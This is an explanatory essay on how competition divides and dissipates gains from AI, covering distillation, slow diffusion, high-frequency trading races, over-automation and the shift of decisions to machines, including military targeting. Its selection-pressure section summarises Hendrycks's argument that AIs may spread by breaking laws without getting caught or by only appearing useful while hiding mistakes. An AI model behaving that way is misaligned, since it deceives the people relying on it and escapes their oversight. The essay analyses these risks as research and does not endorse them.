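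A developer can also train its model on a rival's outputs, which is known as distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers built Alpaca for less than $600 by training an open-weight model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. In a small blind comparison, people preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained this way copied ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities.

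Copying a model's reasoning can work better than copying its answers. DeepSeek made several small open-weight models much better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained reasoning from R1. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

None of these channels gives a follower more chips or data centres, and a developer can limit some of them by restricting access to its best model. But doing so loses sales, so a developer that needs revenue will find it hard to keep its lead secret for long.

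### Why use spreads more slowly than capability

A firm can have access to an excellent model for years without using it much. This idea is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy, which may require new ways of working or new laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in models won't necessarily cause a sudden change in how people work.

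The main difficulty in getting from invention to innovation is that a model can do well on a test without being reliable enough for the job. *Lab vs. Life*, an account of the essay's argument, adds that the tasks easiest to test are often the least like professional work. A program can learn Go by playing against itself millions of times, but developers of self-driving cars needed experience on real roads. Such products have to be in use before they can improve enough for many people to use them.

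Diffusion is slower still. Many early owners of electric factories replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories to suit the work.

In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave figures that show the gap between trying AI and relying on it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He put the resulting increase in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a 25% gain in the hours when people used AI. These are early figures, and the share of hours can grow quickly.

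Critics dispute how slowly AI is spreading. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* presents evidence that people are taking up AI faster than they did most earlier technologies, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024.

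The same post describes one obstacle that was removed quickly. Use of reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically whether to use one. A developer can remove obstacles in its own product with a single release, but it can't rewrite a hospital's procedures or the law on medical liability. OpenAI has, however, begun sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

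Slow diffusion makes a developer's short lead less valuable, because most customers haven't made full use of last year's model when this year's arrives. But it can make a lead more valuable among the firms that use AI. If reorganising work takes five years, a firm that has finished is five years ahead of one that is about to start, even though both rent the same model. The essay therefore gives more support to the view that customers and followers gain at the developers' expense than to the view that slow adopters catch up with quick ones.

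### Where the pattern may not hold

Nordhaus's estimate compares profits with productivity gains, so it leaves out contests like the grain trader's, where being first matters most but one side's profit and the other's loss cancel out across the economy. The low average share for innovators is therefore not evidence that the fastest trader keeps only a small share of the prize.

The argument that AI spreads slowly is also weaker in these contests. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without the slow work of changing an organisation. A trading firm whose programs already place its orders also has little to reorganise, so it can install a better model overnight, and its rivals may lose money the next morning.

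AI also differs from electricity because, as described earlier, developers use each model to help build the next. The journalist Derek Thompson, who praises the original essay, describes an opposing camp that expects this feedback to become recursive self-improvement as AI learns to write its own code. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies.

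Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge in the 2025 guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeats that the framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capable models to remain widely available. They also report that AI agents have improved rapidly on research tasks with easily checked results but can't yet do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

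Their answer is more convincing about the economy than about the contest between developers. A hospital's procedures can delay the benefits of a new model for years, but they don't stop a developer from using that model in its own laboratory. If the developer also kept the model private, rivals could not train on its outputs.

Even then, a long lead alone would not overturn Nordhaus's figure. In the earlier example of an invention worth $1 billion, the inventor's share would rise from 2.3% to only 7% if nobody ever copied it, because customers would get 93% of the benefit from the start. A developer that could charge for half of the benefit would keep 17% of the total if its profit shrank at the historical rate, and 50% if its lead never eroded. It could charge that much only if customers had no good alternative, including carrying on without AI.

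## The view that everyone must match and the gains are lost in the race

Rivals use up some of the gains in trying to beat one another, so those gains reach neither the first mover nor its customers. Economists call this rent dissipation.

### Paying to be first

Anyone in Hirshleifer's corn economy would pay to learn secretly that a good year was coming. If they all hire forecasters, the news reaches everyone at once, nobody can sell worthless promises to an uninformed neighbour, and the forecasters have spent time they could have spent on something useful. Hirshleifer compares this to mining gold for use as money. Prices rise to match the extra gold, so the community is no richer and has lost the miners' labour.

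Overconfidence makes the waste worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to stage and gives the public only $5 of benefit by showing which horse is fastest. An owner who expects to make $90 by betting would not pay for the race alone. But several owners who are each sure of winning will share the cost, although they can't all be right.

To see how competition uses up a prize, suppose two trading firms compete for $10 million a year. The faster firm takes all of it, but if they are equally fast, each gets half on average. Faster equipment costs $3 million a year. The table shows what one firm earns, in millions of dollars.

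| | Rival keeps its old equipment | Rival buys faster equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its old equipment | 5 | 0 |
| Firm buys faster equipment | 7 | 2 |

Buying adds $2 million whatever the rival does, so it is a dominant strategy. Both firms buy, neither is faster than the other, and each earns $2 million instead of $5 million. Together they have spent $6 million of the $10 million prize on equipment. If even faster equipment comes out a year later at the same price and makes the old equipment useless, they face the same choice again.

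More competitors usually means more waste. In a common model of contests, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. N identical firms then spend a combined (N − 1)/N of the prize's value, which is half with two firms and 80% with five.

### How traders race for an out-of-date price

High-frequency trading provides the fullest test of this view, because exchanges keep detailed records and the profit from being first is easy to measure. In a practice called latency arbitrage, traders profit from an out-of-date price before the trader who posted it can change it.

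The owner is usually a market maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell a share and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at £9.99 and to sell up to 1,000 at £10.01. Then stock-index futures jump in Chicago, which means the share is now worth £10.05.

1. The fastest firms all learn of the jump at nearly the same moment. The offer to sell at £10.01 is now out of date.
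2. The market maker sends the exchange a message cancelling the offer, while the other fast firms send orders to buy at £10.01.
3. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If an order to buy comes first, its sender gains 4 pence a share, or £40, at the market maker's expense. Everyone else receives a message saying that they were too late.

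If the market maker and five other firms are equally fast, it has only one chance in six of cancelling in time. To make up for its losses, it has to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, so everyone who trades with it bears the cost.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, show that firms can make this profit without private information. Even if all six firms saw the news at the same instant and had identical computers, the exchange would still have to process one message first. Budish et al. attribute the problem to exchanges handling orders one at a time, and propose frequent batch auctions instead.

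Their theory also explains why faster technology doesn't reduce the prize. The winner's £40 depends on how far the price jumped and how many shares were on offer. If every firm halves its reaction time, the race ends sooner, but the winner still gets £40. In many other industries, competition does reduce the prize, as when accountants who had all rented the same AI model cut the price of a tax return.

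Budish and his co-authors tested this on a trade between stock-index futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. They estimated that this trade alone was worth about $75 million a year.

But the equipment loses its value quickly. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area, at a reported cost of about $300 million. It cut the round-trip time from about 16 milliseconds to 13, but within a few years microwave links were faster.

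### Counting the races in London

Estimates for single trades don't show how common these races are, and ordinary market data can't either. Such data record only trades and changes to the list of current offers. An order that arrives too late causes neither, so the losers of a race don't appear in the data, and the winner's purchase looks like any other.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with the help of Britain's financial regulator. They obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included the exchange's replies to traders whose orders or cancellations had failed.

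They counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share at the same price, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. At least one had to be trying to trade rather than cancel an order. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

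The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers let a message that arrived later win. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for each FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

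Six firms accounted for over 80% of both the wins and the losses. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%. Traders trying to buy or sell at outdated prices won about 90% of races, and traders trying to cancel their orders at those prices won the rest.

The average race was worth only about £2, or half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. In about a fifth of races, the winner lost money, judging by the price a second later.

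These small sums add up to roughly 0.5 basis points of the amount traded, or about £5 on a £100,000 trade. The total cost of trading, measured by how far above the middle of the quoted prices traders buy or how far below it they sell, was a little over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce that cost by 17%.

All these figures depend on how close in time two messages must be to count as a race. A short window misses slightly slower firms that were still competing, while a long one may include traders who were reacting to something else.

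| Longest gap allowed between messages | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of trading volume, all 350 companies | Reduction in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Main estimate, about 200 microseconds on average | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

Their main estimate of race profits across the world's stock markets is about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This is less certain than the London figures because it assumes that trading volume, price movements and race profits are related in a similar way elsewhere. It also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds, which trade in similar ways.

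### Who gets the $5 billion

The $5 billion is what firms compete to win, not what the race wastes. If the fastest firms spent nothing on speed, the whole amount would be a transfer to them from other traders.

Trading firms spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables, specialised computer hardware and highly paid engineers. Society loses to the extent that those engineers and materials could have produced something more useful. But some of the money is only transferred to exchanges, which charge for fast data feeds and for space beside their computers. Budish, Lee and Shim, in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, argue that exchanges earn rents from selling speed and therefore have less reason to adopt rules that would make speed worthless.

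The fastest firms also seem to keep some of the prize. Aquilina and his co-authors cite research by Baron and others (2019), who used Swedish data and found that relatively faster high-frequency traders earned significantly greater profits. The research doesn't separate latency arbitrage from the firms' other trading, but it suggests the race has not used up everyone's gains. Under the contest formula, six identical firms would spend five-sixths of the prize. Real firms differ, and one with better engineers may be able to win just as often while spending less.

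Relative speed also matters less to most traders than is commonly claimed. Participants outside the six leading firms supplied about 58% of the shares and offers that race winners took. Most of these participants had not matched the leaders' speed and were still in business. In the theory, a slow market maker always loses the race for an out-of-date price, but the gap between its buying and selling prices can be wide enough to cover those losses. Only the few firms that wanted to win races faced strong pressure to match.

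The main argument for high-frequency trading is that computers have made trading cheaper. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) describes a theory by Jovanovic and Menkveld in which market makers that can change their prices quickly are more willing to trade because they face less risk of trading at a bad price. This helps buyers and sellers who arrive at different times. But *Liquid speed* (2019) cites work by Menkveld and Zoican which suggests that when fast traders compete to act first, they can make trading harder for everyone else.

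Both could be right about different periods. Trading costs fell mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, while computers were replacing people on trading floors. Firms later began competing over microseconds. The timing doesn't prove what caused the fall, but it fits the idea that investors gained a lot when computers replaced people and very little when those computers became a few microseconds faster.

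In Hirshleifer's model, news has social value only when it changes what people produce, and a share price that adjusts ten microseconds earlier doesn't change what any company produces.

### When every firm replaces its workers

Trading firms use up their gains by spending on speed. Firms can also lose their gains when they all cut costs in ways that leave their customers with less money.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which identical firms decide how many workers to replace with AI. A firm that lays off workers keeps all the savings. Those workers then spend less, but most of the lost sales fall on the firm's rivals, so each firm automates more than would be best for all the firms together.

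For each job that a firm had at the start, its profit changes by

s × a − d × m − k × a²/2

where a is the share of its own jobs that the firm automates and m is the average share across the industry. The saving on each automated job is s, which is the wage minus the cost of AI. The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work, which grows faster than the number of automated jobs because the firm automates the easiest ones first.

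Each automated job reduces the industry's sales by d = λ × (1 − η) × w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits.

Suppose there are five firms, w and k are both 1, AI costs 0.3 per job, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. Then s is 0.7 and d is 0.35. Each firm bears only a fifth of the sales lost through its own layoffs, or 0.07 per automated job. It therefore automates until the cost of fitting in one more AI worker reaches 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.63, which happens at 63% of its jobs. If the five firms decided together, they would count the full loss of 0.35 per job and stop at 35%.

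The difference between the two shares is the over-automation gap. In general it equals d × (1 − 1/N)/k, where N is the number of firms, and here it is 28 percentage points.

| Case | Change in a firm's profit per job (wage = 1) |
|---|---|
| It automates 63% of jobs and its rivals automate none | +0.198 |
| All five firms automate 63% | +0.022 |
| It automates none and its rivals automate 63% | −0.176 |
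| All five firms automate 35% | +0.061 |

Automating 63% of jobs is a dominant strategy. It raises a firm's profit by 0.198 whether the other firms hold back (from 0 to 0.198) or automate too (from −0.176 to 0.022). A rival's adoption therefore makes a firm poorer without making adoption any more attractive, so there is no strategic complementarity. An observer who saw all five firms automate at the same time might well conclude, wrongly, that they were copying each other.

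A single adopter gains 0.198, but almost all of this comes from its four rivals, which lose 0.176 between them. When all five adopt, each keeps only about a third of the 0.061 profit it could have had. Workers lose far more than the firms gain. Even after counting new jobs and benefits, their income falls by 44%, compared with about 25% if the firms had stopped at 35%.

More competition makes this worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the sales lost when it automates. A monopolist would automate only 35% of its jobs. With very many firms, the share would approach 70%, and with these particular numbers each firm's gain would shrink to zero.

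Firms can even end up worse off than they would be without AI, for example when it saves them less. If AI cost 0.5 per job instead of 0.3, each firm would still automate 43% of its jobs but would lose 0.028. A moderate saving from AI is therefore riskier for owners than a large one.

Making AI more productive has a different effect from making it cheaper. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that if an automated job produces more than a worker did, each firm has a further reason to automate, because it hopes to gain market share. But when every firm does this, none gains share, and the over-automation gap grows.

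### Where the money goes

The model's conclusion depends heavily on where firms' wage savings go. In the five-firm example, each firm saves 0.63 in wages per job. Of this, it pays 0.19 for AI, spends 0.20 fitting it into its work, loses 0.22 in sales revenue and keeps 0.02 as profit.

In the basic model, customers save the 0.22 that is counted as a loss, because firms produce as much as before and the price falls until customers buy all of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages in money and don't count this saving. When discussing more productive AI, they acknowledge that lower prices let each dollar buy more and that their measure understates this benefit. Some of what they describe as waste is therefore a gain to customers, as in the view that followers and customers take most of the benefit. That gain doesn't help someone who has lost their job and can't afford the goods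 even at the lower price.

The money firms spend on AI becomes other people's income. The developer pays engineers and chip suppliers, who then spend money too. In the model, none of this spending comes back to the industry.

The result is also sensitive to how much of their lost wages workers recover. The table changes only that number in the five-firm example.

| Share of lost wages recovered | Jobs each firm automates | Jobs they would automate by agreement | Profit per job without agreement | Profit per job with agreement |
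|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | −0.060 | 0.020 |
| 30% | 63% | 35% | 0.022 | 0.061 |
| 60% | 66% | 50% | 0.112 | 0.125 |
| All | 70% | 70% | 0.245 | 0.245 |

If workers recover 60% of their wages, firms lose only about a tenth of the profit they could have made by agreement. If workers recover all of their wages, firms lose none of it. If workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, because most of the extra spending benefits their rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this last case unlikely, since workers who lost their jobs have usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

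Owners can also replace some of the lost spending. The basic model assumes that they spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, each firm in the example would automate 58% of its jobs instead of 63%, which is still well above 35%. Their spending in other industries may matter more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be bigger in a model with several industries, because laid-off workers cut their spending in all of them. But owners and AI developers also spend money in other industries, so including those industries could make the problem bigger or smaller.

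### Unequal firms and later rounds

No firm can come out ahead in a model that assumes all firms are identical. If one of the five firms can use AI at a cost of 0.1 per job while the others still pay 0.3, it automates 83% of its jobs and gains 0.168 per job, even though all its rivals adopt too. Each rival gains only 0.008. Competition eliminates nearly all of the gain a rival would have made by adopting alone, but the stronger firm keeps about half of its own. This resembles the earlier adoption model, in which a firm kept a large return because its rival would have had to pay twice as much for the same system.

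Firms in the model also choose only once. Over several years, workers can retrain and new kinds of work can appear, which would raise the share of lost wages that workers recover and reduce the damage. But firms that had dismissed their staff and rebuilt their operations around AI could not easily undo this, so a mistake in the first year might last for many years. Firms that choose repeatedly can also respond to what their rivals did before, which affects whether they can agree to hold back.

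Companies have begun to cite AI when they cut jobs. In February 2026, the payments company Block laid off nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Such announcements are evidence that firms expect to save money, as every theory of automation predicts, but not that the savings will disappear once rivals follow.

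Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a more demanding test, checking whether profits fall in industries where many firms lay off workers at once. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Lower profits alone would not confirm their theory, because ordinary price competition could also reduce profits by passing the savings on to customers. Researchers would also have to show that sales fell because laid-off workers were spending less. They wrote that, as of March 2026, AI had not yet displaced workers widely or quickly enough to produce the pattern they predict.

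## The view that competition hands decisions to machines whoever profits

The fourth view concerns who makes the decisions, while the first three concern how firms, customers and AI developers divide the gains from better decision systems. Its supporters expect organisations that wait for a person's approval to fall behind those that don't. They therefore expect people to make fewer and fewer decisions, even if competition leaves nobody richer.

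### Selection among organisations

Suppose 100 lenders of equal size compete to make small-business loans. Ninety have an employee approve every loan, and they grow by 5% a year. The other ten let software decide, and they grow by 10% a year. Even if no lender changes its policy, the ten lend as much as the ninety after 47 years. If the ten grew by 50% a year, this would take about six years.

In this example, decisions shift to software without anyone having to change their mind. The ten faster lenders may not even make more profit than the other ninety, since they might pass all their savings on to borrowers. But at ordinary growth rates, selection alone takes decades. The shift happens much sooner if the slower lenders choose to copy the faster ones, though a lender might reasonably keep human approval for its largest loans.

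In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy predicted that autonomous systems would become increasingly dominant wherever decisions involve high stakes, opponents and a need to act quickly. An opponent can exploit the time a person spends deciding, and high stakes increase the harm that delay can do. They thought that warfare, fraud detection and corporate management would benefit from as much intelligence as was available. Their claim goes beyond Omohundro's missile-defence example, where a fast but narrow program is enough.

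High stakes also give an organisation a reason to keep a person in charge, because a malfunction could ruin the organisation. Sotala acknowledged this in later work, and expected large, established companies to hesitate. Startups have less to lose, and one that succeeds with software in charge pressures the established companies to follow. The argument therefore requires only that a few organisations take the risk and that some of them survive.

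### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies this reasoning to AI systems as well as to the organisations that use them. He starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers offer many different models, reuse data and designs from old models in new ones, and copy whatever sells.

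In Hendrycks's scenario, companies at first check an AI's work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, they drop the checks to save money. A company whose AI has produced successful advertisements for a year stops writing detailed instructions and just asks for a new campaign. Eventually it may give the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and dismiss staff. Companies and countries that resist handing over decisions in this way lose to those that don't.

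Owners also choose what limits to place on an AI. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will tend to do better. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI to spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends anything, and he expects selfish AIs to become the most influential.

This conclusion needs more than Lewontin's conditions, because selection can also favour behaviour that people like. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer after users found the older browser slow and unreliable. But Hendrycks points out that an AI could also spread by only appearing useful. That would be harder to notice than a slow browser, since few people could tell if an AI managing their pension was hiding its mistakes. His argument is strongest where buyers can't judge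 a decision even afterwards. It also requires competition to continue, and Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process.

### Losing influence without losing money

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that AIs seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for labour takes about 60%. A coffee company, for example, needs people both to produce the coffee and to buy it.

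If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose much of this influence. Strikes would achieve little, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Those companies could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, so people's loss of influence over the economy would spread to politics and culture. People might still be rich, through shares or state benefits, while having less and less say in what the economy does. Kulveit and his co-authors call this relative disempowerment.

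They expect competition to drive the change and to put companies that insist on strict human oversight at a significant disadvantage. They also describe pressures that have little to do with speed. Employers pay taxes on their workers and must follow wage and safety rules, but few such rules apply to software. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

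This view depends on two main premises, both demanding. The first is that AI will replace people in nearly all intellectual work, whereas earlier machines replaced them only in particular tasks. The second is that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need, which is hard to test because no modern economy has run without human labour. States that live on oil revenue offer an imperfect comparison. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Institutions may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them, although Norway still needs its citizens to work.

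### The cost of keeping a reviewer attentive

People might stop checking AI decisions even in an organisation with no competitors. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) showed why in a model of an employer and a human reviewer. The reviewer of a reliable system spends effort on work that is almost always correct, so the employer must pay more to keep the reviewer attentive as the system improves (Knowledge at Wharton).

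Suppose an insurer uses software to assess claims, and each wrong decision costs it $500. A reviewer who checks carefully catches every error, but won't make the effort for less than $1 a claim. The insurer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for each correct decision. A reviewer who accepts every software decision without checking it still gets the bonus whenever the software is right. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to justify $1 of effort. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $100.

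| Software's error rate | Loss prevented by careful review, per claim | Bonus needed, per claim | Does the insurer pay for review? | Wrong decisions that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $10 | Yes | None |
| 5% | $25 | $20 | Yes | None |
| 1% | $5 | $100 | No | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $1,000 | No | 1 in 1,000 |

An insurer that improves its software from a 5% error rate to 1% therefore stops paying for review. Its cost falls from $20 to $5 a claim, but customers receive wrong decisions that a reviewer used to catch. The insurer gives up review once the error rate falls to about 4.5%, even though review would be worth the effort until the rate fell to 0.2%.

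More elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the software's errors become rarer. With a fixed bonus for each correct answer, it grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the software's error rate. Under other rules it might grow more slowly, but still at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p.

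Their solution is to plant errors. The insurer could secretly put a wrong answer into one claim in 20 and pay the reviewer $20 for catching it. A careful reviewer would then earn an average of $1 a claim, however reliable the software was. This works only if the insurer knows the right answer to each planted case and the reviewer can't tell which cases are planted.

Handing the decision to the machine is only one possible response to Bastani and Cachon's problem. An employer might also delay adopting AI, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, and either would slow the spread of capable AI. The model also leaves out professional pride, though pride may not be enough to make people check the AI's work. *When Thinking Pays Off*, a study of incentives in human-AI collaboration (2025), found that people without enough incentive to check an AI's advice accept it, even when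 their own judgement would do better. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved results, but people then completed fewer tasks, which is a further drawback of careful review for an organisation that competes on speed.

Reviewers may also lose the skill to notice errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a model in which people gain skill by working on cases where the AI fails and lose skill when they leave cases to it. Suppose they gain ten times as much skill from working on one such failure as they lose by delegating one case. If the AI fails on a share p of cases, people must work on a share 1/(1 + 10p) of all cases to stay competent. That is half of all cases if the AI fails 10% of the time and 91% if it fails 1% of the time. At 91%, the AI saves very little work. If people also learned a tenth as much from checking a correct answer as from working on a failure, the 91%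 would fall to 48%, but evidence that people trust machines too readily suggests they learn little this way.

### Decisions in war

War often combines high stakes, opponents and a need for speed, most clearly in missile defence. Suppose ten missiles will land 30 seconds after radar detects them. A person who takes five seconds to approve each interception can approve at most six.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, note that America's Patriot and Aegis systems, in use since the 1980s, fire automatically only once operators have activated that mode. Operators gave up the decision to fire each shot but still chose when to allow automatic fire. The same armed forces did not then automate most of their other decisions, though for much of that time no software could have made those decisions well.

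Militaries also have reasons other than speed to remove operators. The philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out in 2016 that remotely piloted aircraft depend on communication links that an enemy can jam, and that boredom among operators contributes to accidents.

Choosing targets on land usually allows more time. Here software has changed the work without formally taking over the decision. The best-documented example is the American military's Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, it works roughly as follows:

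1. AI models search satellite images and drone video and draw a box around each possible target.
2. Analysts confirm or reject the AI's labels.
3. The software proposes and ranks the weapons that could strike a target, taking into account time, distance and fuel.
4. A user chooses one and orders the strike.

In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

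The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools could cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. He did not identify the tools, according to DefenseScoop. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

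The pace of these strikes is better documented than AI's contribution to it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance.

Cooper's assurance also leaves open how much thought goes into each approval. If 20 people were on duty at all times and handled 1,000 targets a day, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get 48 hours. These figures illustrate how human attention per target falls if a force cuts its staff and keeps the same number of targets; they are not estimates for the Iran campaign. Defense One (2026) warned that the Pentagon's push for faster AI could overwhelm planners' ability to validate data. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control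 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Al-Monitor cites media reports that the targets on the first day included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. AI's role in that strike is unclear, but it is clearer in an earlier case described in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The commander made the decision, but only because Maven's software had drawn attention to the vehicle.

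Shabibi found no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, whereas CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement. Settling this would require comparing error rates for similar strikes with and without Maven.

The Pentagon has also penalised a supplier for limiting what its AI may do. Anthropic's model Claude provided Maven's language abilities. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google reached agreements to provide AI on classified networks. This seems to fit Hendrycks's prediction that AIs with weaker limits will displace those with stronger ones, but only if the replacements accept uses that Anthropic refused. The decision was also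 made by one powerful customer, which could have chosen differently.

Wider uses of AI in military planning are mostly still proposals. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest systems, not yet built, that would help resupply artillery units with ammunition and shorten the 72 hours that American forces need to plan a day's air missions. They identify access to data as the main obstacle, since individual units keep much of it in slides and spreadsheets. This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion than to a rapid handover of decisions to machines.

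Scharre's worry about machine-speed escalation is a forecast too. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he compares such escalation to a flash crash, in which trading programs send share prices tumbling within minutes. Suppose two countries answer every attack with one that is 10% larger. After 60 exchanges, the attacks are about 300 times as large. This takes two months if people spend a day approving each response, which gives leaders time to talk, but only a minute if software responds every second. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent.

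The example fits cyberwarfare better than physical war, but it shows how both sides could lose by delegating decisions to machines while each still feared being slower than the other. This is why some governments have discussed agreements on human control.

### What a wrong decision costs

Organisations can also lose ground by making bad decisions quickly. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million, but other firms did not return to trading by hand. Losses like this give firms a reason to automate more carefully, but not necessarily to hand decisions back to people.

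Legal liability can slow delegation more, because it makes a firm pay for harm to others. A hospital that lets software rule out cancer may have to defend the result to a patient, a regulator or a court, so it has reason to adopt the software only as fast as it can gather evidence that would satisfy them.

Suppose a human check costs $20 and prevents one serious error in every 1,000 decisions. If an error costs the firm $5,000 in refunds and lost business, the check saves $5 on average, so the firm drops it. If injured customers can sue and the average cost of an error rises to $100,000, the check saves $100, so the firm keeps it. But if the software improves until the check prevents only one error in 10,000 decisions, the saving falls to $10, and the firm drops the check. Liability therefore protects human review best while software is unreliable, which is also when review is most useful.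 To keep people involved for longer, lawmakers would have to require human review or raise the penalties.

A legal duty to have someone approve each decision achieves little if that person has ten seconds to decide and no power to refuse. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time" rather than having AI take it from them. They say control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to make a difference, and who must answer for failing to act.

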